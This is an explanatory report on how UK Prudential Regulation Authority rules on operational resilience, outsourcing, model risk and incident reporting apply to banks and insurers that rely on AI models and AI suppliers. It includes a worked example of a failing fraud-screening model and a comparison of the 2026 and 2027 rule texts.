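# The PRA's operational resilience and outsourcing rules as applied to AI

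## The PRA's general rules and why they cover AI

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, building societies, large investment firms and insurers in the United Kingdom. It has no separate rulebook for artificial intelligence, so a bank or insurer that relies on an AI model, or on a company that supplies one, faces the same general requirements as for any other technology. It must be able to keep its most important services running, and it must manage the outside suppliers those services depend on. The PRA finalised its policy on both in March 2021, twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, and the policy took effect a year later.

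The PRA's objectives explain which AI failures concern it. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it seeks to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises and, in insurance, to help secure an appropriate degree of protection for policyholders. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists both objectives and a secondary one on competition. The FCA is responsible for protecting consumers more broadly and has parallel resilience rules for many of the same firms. A chatbot that gives a customer a misleading answer is therefore primarily a matter for the FCA. The PRA becomes concerned when a system's failure could endanger the firm itself, its policyholders or, for the largest firms, the financial system.

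### What binds a firm and what guides it

The PRA's publications differ in force. Firms must obey the rules in the PRA Rulebook. The PRA issues a policy statement at the end of a consultation. Before making rules, it must consider the comments it receives and publish an account of them with its replies. PS6/21, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2021), is mostly such an account, and it explains why the PRA wrote the rules as it did. Its appendices contain the final rules, which firms must follow, and a new supervisory statement.

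A supervisory statement (SS) sets out how the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to comply with its rules, but is not itself a rule. In SS1/21, the statement on keeping services running, the PRA generally uses "must" or "require" for duties that come from the Rulebook, often with a footnote to the rule, and "expects" or "should" for the rest. For example, a rule requires firms to identify their important business services, meaning the services to outside users whose disruption could threaten the things the PRA exists to protect. SS1/21 adds an expectation that firms review this list at least once a year.

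The PRA's expectations still matter a good deal in practice. The PRA regards its resilience policy as an objective basis on which supervisors can assess a firm. The latest version of its SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), tells UK firms to treat it as their primary reference when interpreting the PRA's requirements on suppliers. The Fundamental Rules, which are short and binding, underlie both statements. The sixth requires a firm to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. A firm that departed from an expectation, such as one about planning its exit from an AI supplier, would not automatically have broken a rule, but it would probably have to show its supervisor that it met the underlying rule some other way.

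### The policies of March 2021

The work on resilience began in July 2018 with a discussion paper from the Bank, the PRA and the FCA. They proposed that firms plan around the services they provide rather than individual systems, and that boards set their own limits for disruption, assuming that some or all of the supporting systems will fail. A formal consultation followed in December 2019. The authorities moved its deadline from April to October 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the publication history in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021). The PRA published PS6/21 and SS1/21 on 29 March 2021.

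The rules came into force on 31 March 2022, but firms had until 31 March 2025 to be able to stay within their impact tolerances. *Operational Resilience Risk Management*, a compliance guide from the vendor The Art of Service, gives the same deadline. An impact tolerance is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service. The transition is over, so the rules apply in full to a firm that builds AI into such a service in 2026.

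PS6/21 and SS1/21 cover UK banks, building societies and investment firms designated for PRA supervision. They also cover the Society of Lloyd's, its managing agents and UK insurers under the Solvency II regime, which excludes the smallest insurers. The PRA first proposed that every firm should consider how a disruption would affect UK financial stability. Several respondents objected that firms would struggle to measure this, and the PRA confined the duty to banks it identifies as systemically important and to the largest insurers. The threshold for insurers is gross written premiums above £15 billion or technical provisions (broadly, the reserves held against future claims) above £75 billion, both averaged over three years. A mid-sized bank therefore judges the failure of an AI tool under the PRA's rules by the danger to the bank itself.

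The PRA published SS2/21, on outsourcing and other dealings with suppliers, on the same day as SS1/21, with a separate policy statement, PS7/21, according to PwC's *PRA issues Supervisory Statement (SS2/21) 'Outsourcing and third party risk'*. SS2/21 applies to a wider group than SS1/21: it covers the UK branches of overseas banks and insurers as well as the banks and insurers already mentioned, and some of its requirements and expectations extend to credit unions and small insurers. For example, the London branch of an American bank that buys AI from a supplier is subject to SS2/21 but not SS1/21.

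The PRA expected contracts signed on or after 31 March 2021 to meet SS2/21 by 31 March 2022, and allowed firms to update older ones to comply at the first suitable renewal. Nearly all generative AI contracts are too recent for that allowance. The PRA revised SS2/21 in March 2026 alongside a new policy statement on reporting, *PS7/26*. The revised text takes effect on 18 March 2027, and the November 2024 version applies until then.

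### Why rules that hardly mention AI apply to it

An AI supplier is an outside company that provides a firm with an AI model or with a product or service built on one. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a supplier's computers and is used by the firm over a network. A model that the firm runs itself is on computers the firm controls, whoever built the model. The PRA's general rules can apply to all of these because of how the PRA defined its terms.

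The Rulebook defines an important business service as one that a firm, or another person on its behalf, provides to another person, and whose disruption could pose a risk of the kinds already described. The definition does not mention software or models. According to the authorities' joint paper, the PRA added the words about another person acting on the firm's behalf late, partly to make sure that the policy captured third parties. If a bank's payments service depends on a hosted model that screens transactions for fraud, the service is payments, and its importance does not depend on whether clerks, fixed rules or a neural network do the screening.

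The rules can also cover AI that customers never see. The PRA does not want firms to list internal functions such as payroll as important business services in their own right, but it expects the parts of a firm that are critical to delivering an important business service to be resilient. In its example, a trade cannot go ahead until the risk management function clears it, so the clearance process has to be resilient, but the risk management function as a whole does not. The example does not involve AI, but it is a small step to infer that the same reasoning applies when an AI model controls the clearance.

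SS2/21 also defines third parties broadly, as organisations with a business relationship or contract to provide a firm with any product or service. The text dated March 2022 lists "off-the-shelf" machine learning models among the purchases that may fall outside the definition of outsourcing. The PRA still expects firms to assess the materiality and risks of all their third-party arrangements, whether or not they count as outsourcing, though the classification affects how much a firm then has to do. It also expects a firm to stay within its impact tolerances even when third parties help to deliver the service.

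### The discussion of 2022 and 2023

*DP5/22* (October 2022), a joint discussion paper by the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, sets out how this reasoning applies to AI. The authorities describe their general approach as technology-neutral, meaning that their rules do not usually mandate or prohibit specific technologies. They may still issue rules or guidance for a single technology, particularly where firms find it hard to tell how existing rules apply. One of their examples of such guidance is the paragraph of SS2/21 that mentions machine learning models.

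In a 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England and its co-authors said that the operational resilience requirements apply to AI when it supports an important business service, whether the firm or a third party developed it. Firms should set an impact tolerance for each such service. Where a third party supplied the model, the outsourcing rules and SS2/21 also apply. The authorities added that a failure or cyberattack at one supplier could disrupt AI services at many firms at once, and that some providers of data and AI models might in time become critical third parties, meaning suppliers important enough to the financial system for direct oversight. The paper is good evidence of how the authorities read their own rules in 2022, but it did not add to those rules, because a discussion paper creates neither requirements nor expectations.

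The paper asked the industry and the public nineteen questions, with answers due by February 2023. The authorities wanted to know whether a definition of AI in their rulebooks would help, which risks to prioritise, where existing regulation needed clarifying or extending, and whether a named senior manager should be accountable for AI. None of the questions was specifically about outside suppliers, but respondents mentioned suppliers in their answers to at least six.

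The authorities summarised the 54 responses a year later in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). Most respondents opposed a definition of AI for financial services because they thought it would quickly become outdated, be too broad or too narrow, and fit poorly with technology neutrality. They thought that many of the risks were not unique to AI and that existing frameworks could deal with them. Some named SS1/21 and SS2/21 as relevant.

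Respondents were less comfortable about suppliers. They told the Bank of England and its fellow regulators that AI providers do not always give firms enough information to govern the products they buy. They wanted providers to supply evidence of responsible development, independent validation and continuing governance, so that firms could assess the risks themselves. Some doubted that every firm had the expertise to carry out proper checks even with that evidence. Some also expected firms to buy more AI as a ready-made service, which would make them more dependent on technology companies and could leave them using models and underlying data that they did not fully understand. Respondents also asked for clearer guidance on vendors and on who is accountable for what when a firm outsources. One suggested measuring how easily a firm could turn an AI system off without disrupting its business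 services, which is close to the central question in the resilience rules.

It is hard to judge how widely firms shared these worries, because the summary is anonymous and mostly reports what "some" or "several" respondents thought, without numbers. Banks and industry bodies made up over two-fifths of the respondents, and banks have an obvious interest in making their suppliers do more of the work. Still, the answers show a real tension, since respondents wanted the general rules to stay general but also wanted to know what those rules meant for an AI vendor that would not disclose information.

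The authorities did not resolve the issue in the feedback statement, which contains no policy proposals. When they set out their position again in April 2024, the law firm Hogan Lovells concluded that prescriptive AI rules for financial firms were unlikely in the foreseeable future. The PRA and the Bank have since said more about AI in letters and statements.

### Model risk and SS1/23

One Prudential Regulation Authority document, *SS1/23* (2023), addresses AI by name. It has been in effect since 17 May 2024 and concerns model risk, which is roughly the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model falls short. They apply to vendors' models as well as a firm's own, and the supporting detail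 includes AI techniques such as machine learning.

SS1/23 covers whether a model is sound and well governed, while the resilience rules cover whether the service survives when the model or its supplier fails. The bank with the fraud-screening model could have validated it thoroughly, documented it and put a capable manager in charge, but still have a resilience problem if it can't process payments when the supplier's data centre goes down. If the supplier's service runs without interruption but the model gets steadily worse at spotting fraud, the bank has a model risk problem, at least at first.

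The two sets of expectations overlap somewhat. DP5/22 describes operational resilience as including backup plans for a model whose output deteriorates beyond an accepted threshold. If the fraud model became so unreliable that the bank had to suspend payments, both sets of expectations would apply.

SS1/23 also covers far fewer firms. The PRA originally proposed to apply it to all UK banks, building societies and designated investment firms. In *PS6/23*, it narrowed the scope to those with permission to use internal models, which are firms' own models for calculating how much capital they must hold. SS1/23 does not apply to insurers.

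| Kind of firm | Resilience rules and SS1/21 | SS2/21 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank, building society or designated investment firm with internal model permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same kinds of firm without that permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK Solvency II insurer, Lloyd's and its managing agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK branch of an overseas bank or insurer | No | Yes | No |
| Credit union or small insurer outside Solvency II | No | In part | No |

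SS1/23 therefore places no obligations on an insurer that settles claims with a hosted model, or on a small bank that uses one to screen payments. Each firm still has to consider how its policyholders or its own finances would be affected if the model stopped working, and what it knows about the company that runs the model.

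## Impact tolerances for services that depend on AI

Under SS1/21, a firm lists its important business services, decides how much disruption to each it could tolerate, maps what each depends on, and tests whether it could stay within that limit if something went badly wrong. These tasks are the same for a service that uses AI, but some become harder, especially when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers.

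### Finding the AI in a service

In SS1/21, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms for a relatively short list of services, each with identifiable users outside the firm. An AI tool that only staff use does not belong on the list. But if a firm cannot deliver a listed service without the tool, as with the clearance step in the PRA's trading example, it has to include the tool in its mapping, testing and any repairs.

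The deciding factor is therefore whether the service depends on the AI tool. A bank whose staff use an assistant to summarise meetings could lose it for a week without customers noticing. If an insurer's claims handlers cannot approve a payment until a model has read the medical evidence, the service depends on the model, although policyholders never see it. Dependence can also develop over time. An insurer might introduce the claims model as a convenience and later cut the staff who used to read the evidence. The PRA expects firms to review their list and mapping after a significant change, without waiting for the annual review. Losing the ability to do the work by hand would probably count as a significant change.

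How a firm describes a service also matters. In PS6/21, the Bank of England suggests that a bank that can supply cash through several channels might do better to name the service "access to cash" than cash machines. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that lets customers freeze lost cards is one channel for the card-freezing service. Its failure matters less if the telephone line can handle the extra calls. The PRA warns firms not to assume that other providers will step in.

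### Setting the limit

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's Rulebook, a bank must set each impact tolerance at the first point where disruption would pose one of the risks that make the service important. The tolerance always includes a length of time or a deadline, along with any other relevant measures, such as the number or value of transactions. To find this point, a bank can imagine the service being unavailable for a given period, judge the damage, and lengthen the period until the disruption would pose one of those risks. The tolerance must also apply at peak times.

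The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will occur and to ignore its cause and probability when they set a tolerance. A firm therefore can't justify a longer tolerance by its AI supplier's excellent availability record, or a shorter one by its board's distrust of AI. If a bank replaces fixed fraud rules with a model, its tolerance for payments should stay the same unless the service itself has changed.

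AI may make impact tolerances harder to set when several services share a model. A bank might use one hosted model to screen payments, check new customers' identities and sort incoming complaints, so a single outage would disrupt all three. Seven respondents to the PRA's consultation argued that the failure of several services at once was more likely to threaten the PRA's objectives than the failure of one. In response, the PRA asked firms to consider the failure of related services, including those that share resources, when they set each tolerance.

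Firms that the FCA also regulates may need a second tolerance for the same service, based on harm to customers. SS1/21 gives the example of a custodian, a firm that holds securities for others, which judges that disruption could harm customers after six hours and threaten the custodian itself after eight. The custodian can concentrate on the six-hour limit if it can show that it has considered the PRA's objectives and tested with the PRA's eight-hour limit in mind.

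### Suppliers and rapid change as excuses

A firm must be able to stay within its impact tolerances during a severe but plausible disruption. The PRA holds it responsible for a breach even if a third party causes it, for example when a supplier's hosted model goes down. The same applies when another company in the firm's group runs the model, because the PRA thinks firms often underestimate the risk of such arrangements.

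SS1/21 contains one possible concession in paragraph 4.2, where the PRA accepts that "rapid technological change" may be a reason for missing a tolerance, because improving resilience can take time in those conditions. AI models and suppliers change quickly enough for firms to be tempted to rely on this. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model or cross-border services as good reasons, since it regards both as weaknesses that the firm should address.

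The concession looks narrow. The PRA does not define rapid technological change, it says only that such change "may" be a reason, and the binding rule contains no matching exception. The PRA also wrote the paragraph when firms had four years to reach the required standard. It calls such change an "incident", which better describes something that happens to a firm than something the firm has chosen. A bank that faced a sudden improvement in attackers' AI tools would therefore have a fair argument. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that this threat will feature in the Bank's 2027 stress test. The argument would be poor if a bank had moved its fraud screening to a new model before arranging a fallback. Either bank would still need a plan, with dates, for fixing the weakness.

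### Mapping and testing

Mapping means identifying and documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that a service needs, including any that third parties supply. For a payments service with a hosted fraud model, a useful map would probably show the model and its version, the cloud company that hosts it, the network connection, the customer data the model receives, the score above which it blocks a payment, and the staff who review blocked payments. The PRA expects the map to be detailed enough for the firm to find weaknesses and design tests. Firms should also understand how far they rely on their suppliers' own suppliers, though the PRA does not prescribe mapping down to that level.

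Maps of services that depend on AI may go out of date quickly. Three respondents told the PRA that frequent updates would be difficult. The PRA replied that a map has to be current to be usable, and that a change is material if it makes the map less useful for finding weaknesses or for testing. A supplier's routine update to a model might not be material, but a new version that scored payments on a different scale could be, because the bank's blocking threshold and fallback procedures might no longer work as documented.

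Scenario testing then shows whether the firm could stay within its tolerance. Seventeen respondents asked the PRA what "severe but plausible" meant. It declined to give a detailed definition or a list of scenarios, because a list might limit what firms tested. It suggests that firms draw on past incidents and near misses, and make tests harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. Firms that change their operations more often should test more often, which is likely to affect firms that replace AI models frequently.

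Firms would find it hard to dismiss the failure of an AI supplier as implausible. The PRA suggests a failure at a third party as a scenario for firms to test, though it accepts that some firms could not cope without essential infrastructure such as power or telecommunications. The Bank of England is running a test of disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties during 2026, with findings due in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

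It is less clear how much evidence a firm needs from the supplier. Five respondents warned that large suppliers might be slow or unwilling to help firms with little bargaining power. In PS6/21, the PRA replied that it would be proportionate, and that a firm might only need to show that it had satisfied itself about the supplier's own testing. techUK, a trade body, interprets the PRA's latest priorities more strictly in *What the Bank of England’s 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026). It says that supplier assurances are no longer enough, and that firms must be able to demonstrate that services would continue if a critical technology provider failed. Financial Institutions News' *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans* (2026) reported that the PRA had also told banks and building societies it wanted better resilience testing in 2026.

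These positions can be reconciled. A supplier's test results can show how fast the supplier would restore the model, but not whether the bank could process payments in the meantime. The bank can test that without the supplier's help.

### When the service runs but the answers are wrong

AI can fail while every system appears to be working. For example, after a faulty update, a fraud model might begin to approve stolen-card payments while still responding as quickly as before. Under paragraph 6.6 of SS1/21, a service that continues but "has insufficient integrity is not within the impact tolerance", and the PRA expects firms to test recovery plans for failures of integrity as well as availability.

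The PRA also recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure that the underlying data are sound. It does not want a tolerance to force a firm into inappropriate action. A bank that discovers its fraud model is unreliable may therefore decide to stop payments, and even to miss its deadline for resuming them. The PRA expects firms to consider such circumstances when they set their tolerances.

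The Bank's 2022 cyber stress test explored a similar problem without AI. In their letter *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) describe a hypothetical attacker who altered payee data at two firms, with help from an insider, to redirect retail payments. The exercise supported the view that trying to recover by the end of the day on which payments were due could sometimes do more damage than missing that deadline. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, changed its tolerance for payments to allow for this. Breeden and Mackinnon also urge firms to prepare sources of clean data and check the capacity of their fallback systems.

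But the scenario began after someone had detected and confirmed an attack, and the test did not examine the controls that would have detected it. Under SS1/21, firms should likewise concentrate their scenario tests on response and recovery. That works well for an outage, which staff notice almost at once, but a model's wrong answers may go unnoticed for hours or weeks.

SS1/21 does not specify when to start counting the disruption in such a case. Read literally, paragraph 6.6 puts the service outside its tolerance as soon as its integrity becomes insufficient, which is hard to reconcile with a tolerance that allows some hours of disruption. It makes more sense to treat the unsound service as disrupted and count the hours. The rules suggest counting from the start of the fault, because they tie the tolerance to the risk that disruption creates, and losses build up whether or not anyone has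 noticed. This is an inference, and a supervisor could take a different view. A firm might prefer to count from discovery, because nobody can respond to an unknown fault.

The PRA also does not define "insufficient". Even a good fraud model misses some fraud and blocks some honest customers every day, so a firm has to decide how bad the results must be before it regards the service as disrupted. Under the rules, it can include a measure of this in the impact tolerance, such as the value of payments that pass through without sound screening.

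### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank clears 100,000 payments an hour, and each one must pass a hosted fraud model. The bank's impact tolerance is that volume may stay below 70% of normal, or 70,000 payments an hour, for at most six hours.

The model fails at 09:00 and payments stop. From 11:00, a simple rules engine and a team of staff clear 62,000 payments an hour. This is still below 70,000, so the time continues to count towards the six-hour limit, and the bank breaches its tolerance at 15:00. Capacity for another 8,000 payments an hour would have prevented the breach.

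Suppose instead that the bank can also bring in a second model, from a different supplier, at 14:00, and that this model clears a further 30,000 an hour. The total rises to 92,000, the disruption ends after five hours for the purposes of the tolerance, and the bank stays within its limit.

The bank's customers may not feel that the disruption is over. About 200,000 payments were waiting by 11:00 and 314,000 by 14:00, and the queue still grows by 8,000 an hour at the new rate if payments keep arriving at the normal pace. A tolerance based only on hourly volume doesn't measure this backlog. The bank could add a limit on the number of delayed payments, one of the measures SS1/21 suggests using alongside time.

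Now suppose the model keeps running but its results are unreliable from 09:00, and the bank discovers this at 14:00. By then, half a million payments have gone through without reliable screening, with no drop in volume. The bank suspends the model. If the fallbacks take as long to start as before, the rules engine and staff are ready at 16:00 and the second model at 19:00.

| Case | Clock starts | Sound service back above 70% | Hours of disruption | Outcome |
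|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, rules engine and staff only | 09:00 | Not by 15:00 | More than 6 | Breach at 15:00 |
| Outage, with second model | 09:00 | 14:00 | 5 | Within tolerance |
| Unsound results, counted from the start of the fault | 09:00 | 19:00 | 10 | Breach at 15:00 |
| Unsound results, counted from discovery | 14:00 | 19:00 | 5 | Within tolerance |

The fallbacks are the same in the last three cases. If disruption is measured from the start of the fault, detection and recovery together must take no more than six hours. Recovery takes five, so the bank has to discover the problem by 10:00. Even with the second model on permanent standby, the bank would need two hours to bring in the rules engine and staff required to get above 70%, so discovery at 14:00 would still mean seven hours of disruption.

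The bank therefore needs to spend money on detecting faults as well as on fallbacks. It could send the model test payments with known answers every few minutes, or watch for sudden changes in the share of payments that the model blocks. If it relied on customers to report missed fraud, it might not learn of the problem for days, and no fallback could then keep the disruption within six hours. The bank would also need to check the half a million payments after the service recovered.

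### What the board has to approve

A firm's board must approve its important business services, its impact tolerances and a written self-assessment of its compliance. In the example, the board would have approved the six hours and the 70%, and would also need to decide whether payments screened by an unsound model count towards the 70%. Individual directors need not be technical experts, but the PRA expects the board as a whole to know enough to challenge senior managers.

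The self-assessment describes the firm's mapping and tests, the weaknesses it has found and its plans to fix them. It should also specify the scenarios in which the firm could not stay within a tolerance. The PRA wants firms to test some scenarios that they expect to fail, and five hours of undetected errors in the fraud model would be a good one to include. The board must judge whether each failure is acceptable and be able to explain why. The firm doesn't have to publish the self-assessment, but it must give the PRA the current version on request, along with any others from the previous three years.

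### Reporting an AI incident from March 2027

From 18 March 2027, firms must also report serious incidents under new rules, which the Bank of England explains in SS1/26. An operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either disrupts a service to a user outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data, or both. In one of the PRA's examples of linked events, a cloud provider's data centre fails and a bank then can't switch to another vendor. The same could easily happen when an AI supplier has an outage.

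The firm must report the incident if it could pose the same kinds of risk that make a business service important. Relevant factors include damage to the firm's reputation, the number of transactions it can't process, inaccurate customer data and the risk of exceeding an impact tolerance. These factors are guidance, and the firm judges the risk using the information it has at the time. UK branches of overseas banks must also report incidents, although SS1/21 does not apply to them.

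A firm may have to report an incident even if it stays within every impact tolerance and the incident affects no important business service. Seven respondents asked the PRA to limit reporting to material disruption of important business services. In PS7/26, the Bank of England explains that the PRA refused because other services can also fail badly enough to endanger a firm. A planned interruption with well-managed risks is unlikely to reach the reporting threshold.

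The firm reports an incident on one form, in three phases. The PRA expects the first part within 24 hours of the firm determining that the incident has met a threshold, though it accepts that a firm may need longer if the incident is taking up all its resources. The firm updates the form after significant changes, such as finding the cause or resolving the incident. It completes the final part within 30 working days of the resolution, or within 60 if it can't meet that deadline, for example because it is waiting for information from a third party. A bank that depends on an AI supplier to explain why a model failed may well need the extra time. Until the new rules begin, firms notify the PRA under its existing general requirements, which will continue alongside the new ones.

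In the hypothetical outage, the bank would almost certainly have to report, because payments to outside users stopped and the PRA gives delays to a significant number of payments as an example of a reportable incident. If managers concluded at 10:30 that the outage could endanger the bank, the PRA would expect the first part of the form by 10:30 the next day. The bank would still have to report even though the second model succeeded at 14:00, and it would record that success in an update.

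The unsound model is harder to classify. If it blocked honest customers' payments, it disrupted a service. If it let fraudulent payments through, the service continued, but the model gave customers' transactions false risk scores, which arguably impaired the integrity of data relating to those customers. SS1/26 mentions data that become inaccurate or untrustworthy but does not discuss model outputs. With half a million payments affected, a cautious bank would report the incident.

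The bank's 24 hours to report would start only once it had found the fault and judged it serious enough to report, which would be some time after 14:00. The bank could therefore breach its tolerance at 15:00, measured from the start of the fault, and still report on time. If its engineers had caught the faulty update before it affected any customer, the incident would have been a near miss, which firms do not have to report under these rules. The PRA may therefore learn little from these reports about AI failures that firms catch before customers are affected.

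## When an AI supplier counts as outsourcing, and what the firm must then do

A bank can arrange fallbacks for its own service but has far less control over the company that runs its model. SS2/21 covers that relationship, from choosing a supplier to leaving it in an emergency. The PRA's expectations depend on whether the arrangement is outsourcing and whether it is material, which a firm must assess separately.

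### Outsourcing and materiality

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a provider performs a process, service or activity "which would otherwise be undertaken by the firm itself". In SS2/21, the PRA adds that firms should consider whether the provider will do this on a recurrent or ongoing basis. Whether an arrangement counts as outsourcing does not depend on how important the work is.

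Materiality depends on the harm a failure could cause. From 18 March 2027, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Notification of Third-Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026) defines a third-party arrangement as material if its disruption or failure could pose one of the risks that make a business service important. An arrangement is also material if its failure could cast serious doubt on the firm's ability to meet core requirements, such as the resilience rules or the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for remaining authorised.

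SS2/21 refers to AI technology in two places. Paragraph 2.4 lists purchases that may not be outsourcing, including "off-the-shelf" machine learning models, samples of the data used to train and test them, open source software and machine learning libraries. A table of examples that the PRA added in March 2026 includes "The use of AI models for trading" among the services the PRA would generally expect to be material.

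Paragraph 2.4 is about whether an arrangement is outsourcing and the table is about whether it is material, so these entries are consistent. A bank that buys a finished trading model and runs it on its own servers may not be outsourcing, since its own staff and systems still do the trading. The purchase is still material if a fault in the model could cause losses large enough to endanger the bank.

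The PRA originally proposed a broader definition of outsourcing, under which firms would presume that anything a third party did for them in a "prudential context" was outsourcing. Twelve respondents objected that this blurred the line between outsourcing and other purchases. In PS7/21, the PRA dropped the presumption and told firms to focus more on their dependencies and risks than on definitions.

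### What changes in March 2027

The version of SS2/21 that applies until 18 March 2027 has the same paragraph 2.4 but no table of examples and no mention of trading models. It also differs on several other points that affect AI.

| Point | Before 18 March 2027 | From 18 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Material arrangements defined in the Rulebook | Outsourcing only | All third-party arrangements |
| Effect of a failure that makes an arrangement material | Could "materially impair" the firm's soundness or compliance | Could "pose a risk to or materially impair" them |
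| Supplier receives confidential data | May make the arrangement material | PRA expects firms to treat it as material |
| Controls on material arrangements that are not outsourcing | As robust as for equivalent outsourcing | Proportionate, risk-based and suitable |
| Advance notice to the PRA | A rule for material outsourcing, an expectation for other material arrangements | A rule for both |

The PRA probably does not intend its new criterion on confidential data to be read literally, since it could then cover a great many AI tools. An assistant that summarises meetings, for example, would become material as soon as staff used it in a confidential meeting, even if the bank could manage without it for a week. The binding definition depends on the harm a failure could do, and the Bank of England says in PS7/26 that firms need only submit information on third parties they judge to pose a significant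 risk to the PRA's objectives. But a leak is also a kind of failure, so a bank that classed the assistant as non-material would need to have considered what the supplier could expose.

### Four cases

The PRA has not worked through these cases, so the answers are mostly inferences from its definitions and examples.

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to use, and runs it on its own servers to assess loan applications. This is probably not outsourcing, because the developer does no continuing work for the bank. A free download may not be an "arrangement" with the developer either, but the PRA's examples of third-party arrangements include open source software, so it would be safer to treat it as one. The arrangement could be material if bad lending decisions could endanger the bank. The developer cannot switch off the bank's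 copy, but it might not fix faults in it. If the bank instead rents the servers from a cloud company, it must also assess that contract.

A bank that calls a hosted model for every loan decision is probably outsourcing, even if the model is general-purpose and the bank would never have built it. The relevant activity is assessing borrowers, which the bank would otherwise do with its own staff or software. The arrangement is also very likely to be material. In PS7/21, the PRA says it expects firms to treat all outsourcing that supports an important business service as material, and from March 2027 the transfer of applicants' financial details would be another reason to treat it as material.

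AI inside another product is harder to classify. An insurer might buy claims software from a vendor that sends medical evidence to another company's model. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a one-off purchase such as a software licence is not outsourcing, while software that a vendor runs online needs controls that match its importance, whatever the firm calls it. If the vendor does part of the claims work on a continuing basis, the insurer is probably outsourcing to the vendor, and the vendor is sub-outsourcing the reading of evidence to the model company. Even if the arrangement is not outsourcing, the model company still matters, because the definition of a third-party arrangement includes products and services from sub-contractors. The insurer may not know about the model company if the vendor added the AI in an update.

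Among AI tools, those that monitor for cyberattacks are closest to the PRA's examples. In paragraph 5.11A, "Firm A" uses a third party to automate parts of its cybersecurity. The third party's system fails, the tool stops working, and an attacker compromises sensitive customer data. The PRA uses the example to show how a failure could threaten its objectives, and it generally expects cybersecurity services that a third party builds and monitors to be material. It does not say that Firm A's tool uses AI, but the result should be the same if it does. The arrangement is probably outsourcing if the supplier monitors the bank's network, and less clearly so if the bank's own team operates the supplier's software. An AI tool could also miss an attack while still running. The PRA's reference to "a defect or failure" in performance is broad enough to cover that.

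### Which duties apply

The more detailed expectations in SS2/21 formally apply only to material outsourcing. The table shows the position under the March 2026 text.

| Duty | Arrangements it applies to |
|---|---|
| Assess materiality and risks, and carry out proportionate due diligence | All third-party arrangements |
| Have a written agreement | All outsourcing |
| Protect data and define who is responsible for it | Material outsourcing, and other third-party arrangements that involve a transfer of data |
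| Agree detailed contract terms and full audit rights, control sub-outsourcing, and plan for continuity and exit | Material outsourcing |

For a material arrangement that is not outsourcing, such as the downloaded lending model, paragraph 2.6 asks for suitable controls that reflect the arrangement's importance and risks. The current text also says that these controls must be as robust as those on outsourcing, though they need not be the same. The PRA removed that comparison from the new text, and its feedback in PS7/26 doesn't explain why.

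The change may make little difference in practice, because the resilience rules apply whether or not an arrangement is outsourcing. Paragraph 5.9 also tells firms that if they expect a third-party arrangement to become material, they should prepare it to meet the "applicable" expectations on contracts, data, audit, sub-outsourcing and exit. The bank with the downloaded model could hardly demand an audit of a developer it has no real relationship with, but it could test the model itself, keep a secure copy and have another way of assessing loans.

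### Choosing a supplier and agreeing terms

Before outsourcing anything material, a firm should examine the supplier's finances, expertise, resources, security and sub-outsourced providers, and look for an alternative supplier. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that a general record of good performance may not be enough to show that a supplier can meet the firm's particular needs. That applies strongly to AI, because a model that does well on public tests may do badly on a bank's own loan applications. The bank can test the model on past applications, but the results may not hold for the next version.

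The contract for a material outsourcing arrangement should describe the function, set measurable service levels and give notice periods for ending the agreement. It should also require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect its performance. AI suppliers regularly replace and retire models, but the PRA does not mention either practice. A bank could cover them within the standard terms by naming the model version in the description, including an error rate on an agreed set of test cases in the service levels, and requiring notice of any replacement.

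A supplier's notice period may be too short for a bank to replace a model. Suppose a supplier gives 90 days' notice that it will retire a model, and the bank needs 60 days to test a replacement, then another 45 to adjust its lending process and get approval. The bank needs 105 days, so it would have to go without a model for 15 days or use one it had not finished checking.

Large suppliers may refuse to change their standard terms. Seven respondents to the PRA's original consultation said that negotiating with them could be hard, and some pointed to the weak position of smaller firms. The PRA replied in PS7/21 that an imbalance of power did not justify accepting terms that fell short of its expectations. But it added paragraph 6.5, under which a firm should tell the PRA if a supplier in a material outsourcing arrangement cannot or will not agree to terms that would help the firm comply.

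Paragraph 6.5 does not excuse the firm, and the PRA does not say what it will do with the information. The PRA can address its expectations only to the firms it regulates, so it can't use SS2/21 to make an AI company sign anything. A bank in this position might have to limit its use of the model so that a failure would not be serious, or choose another supplier.

### Data and audits

When a material arrangement involves a transfer of data, the PRA expects the firm to classify the data, identify the risks and agree suitable levels of availability, confidentiality and integrity. "If appropriate", the firm should also obtain documents on where the data came from, to satisfy itself that they were collected and processed lawfully.

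It is unclear whether this covers the data a supplier used to train its model. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to interpret "data" very broadly, and the term may include social media data collected and analysed to provide financial services. It is therefore reasonable to ask about training data, but "if appropriate" allows for a supplier that can give only a general description.

SS2/21 includes procedures for deleting a firm's data, wherever the supplier may have stored them, once the contract has ended and nobody needs access to them. An AI supplier can delete files, but it may not be able to remove what a model has learned from them. A firm can avoid this problem by prohibiting the supplier from training models on its data.

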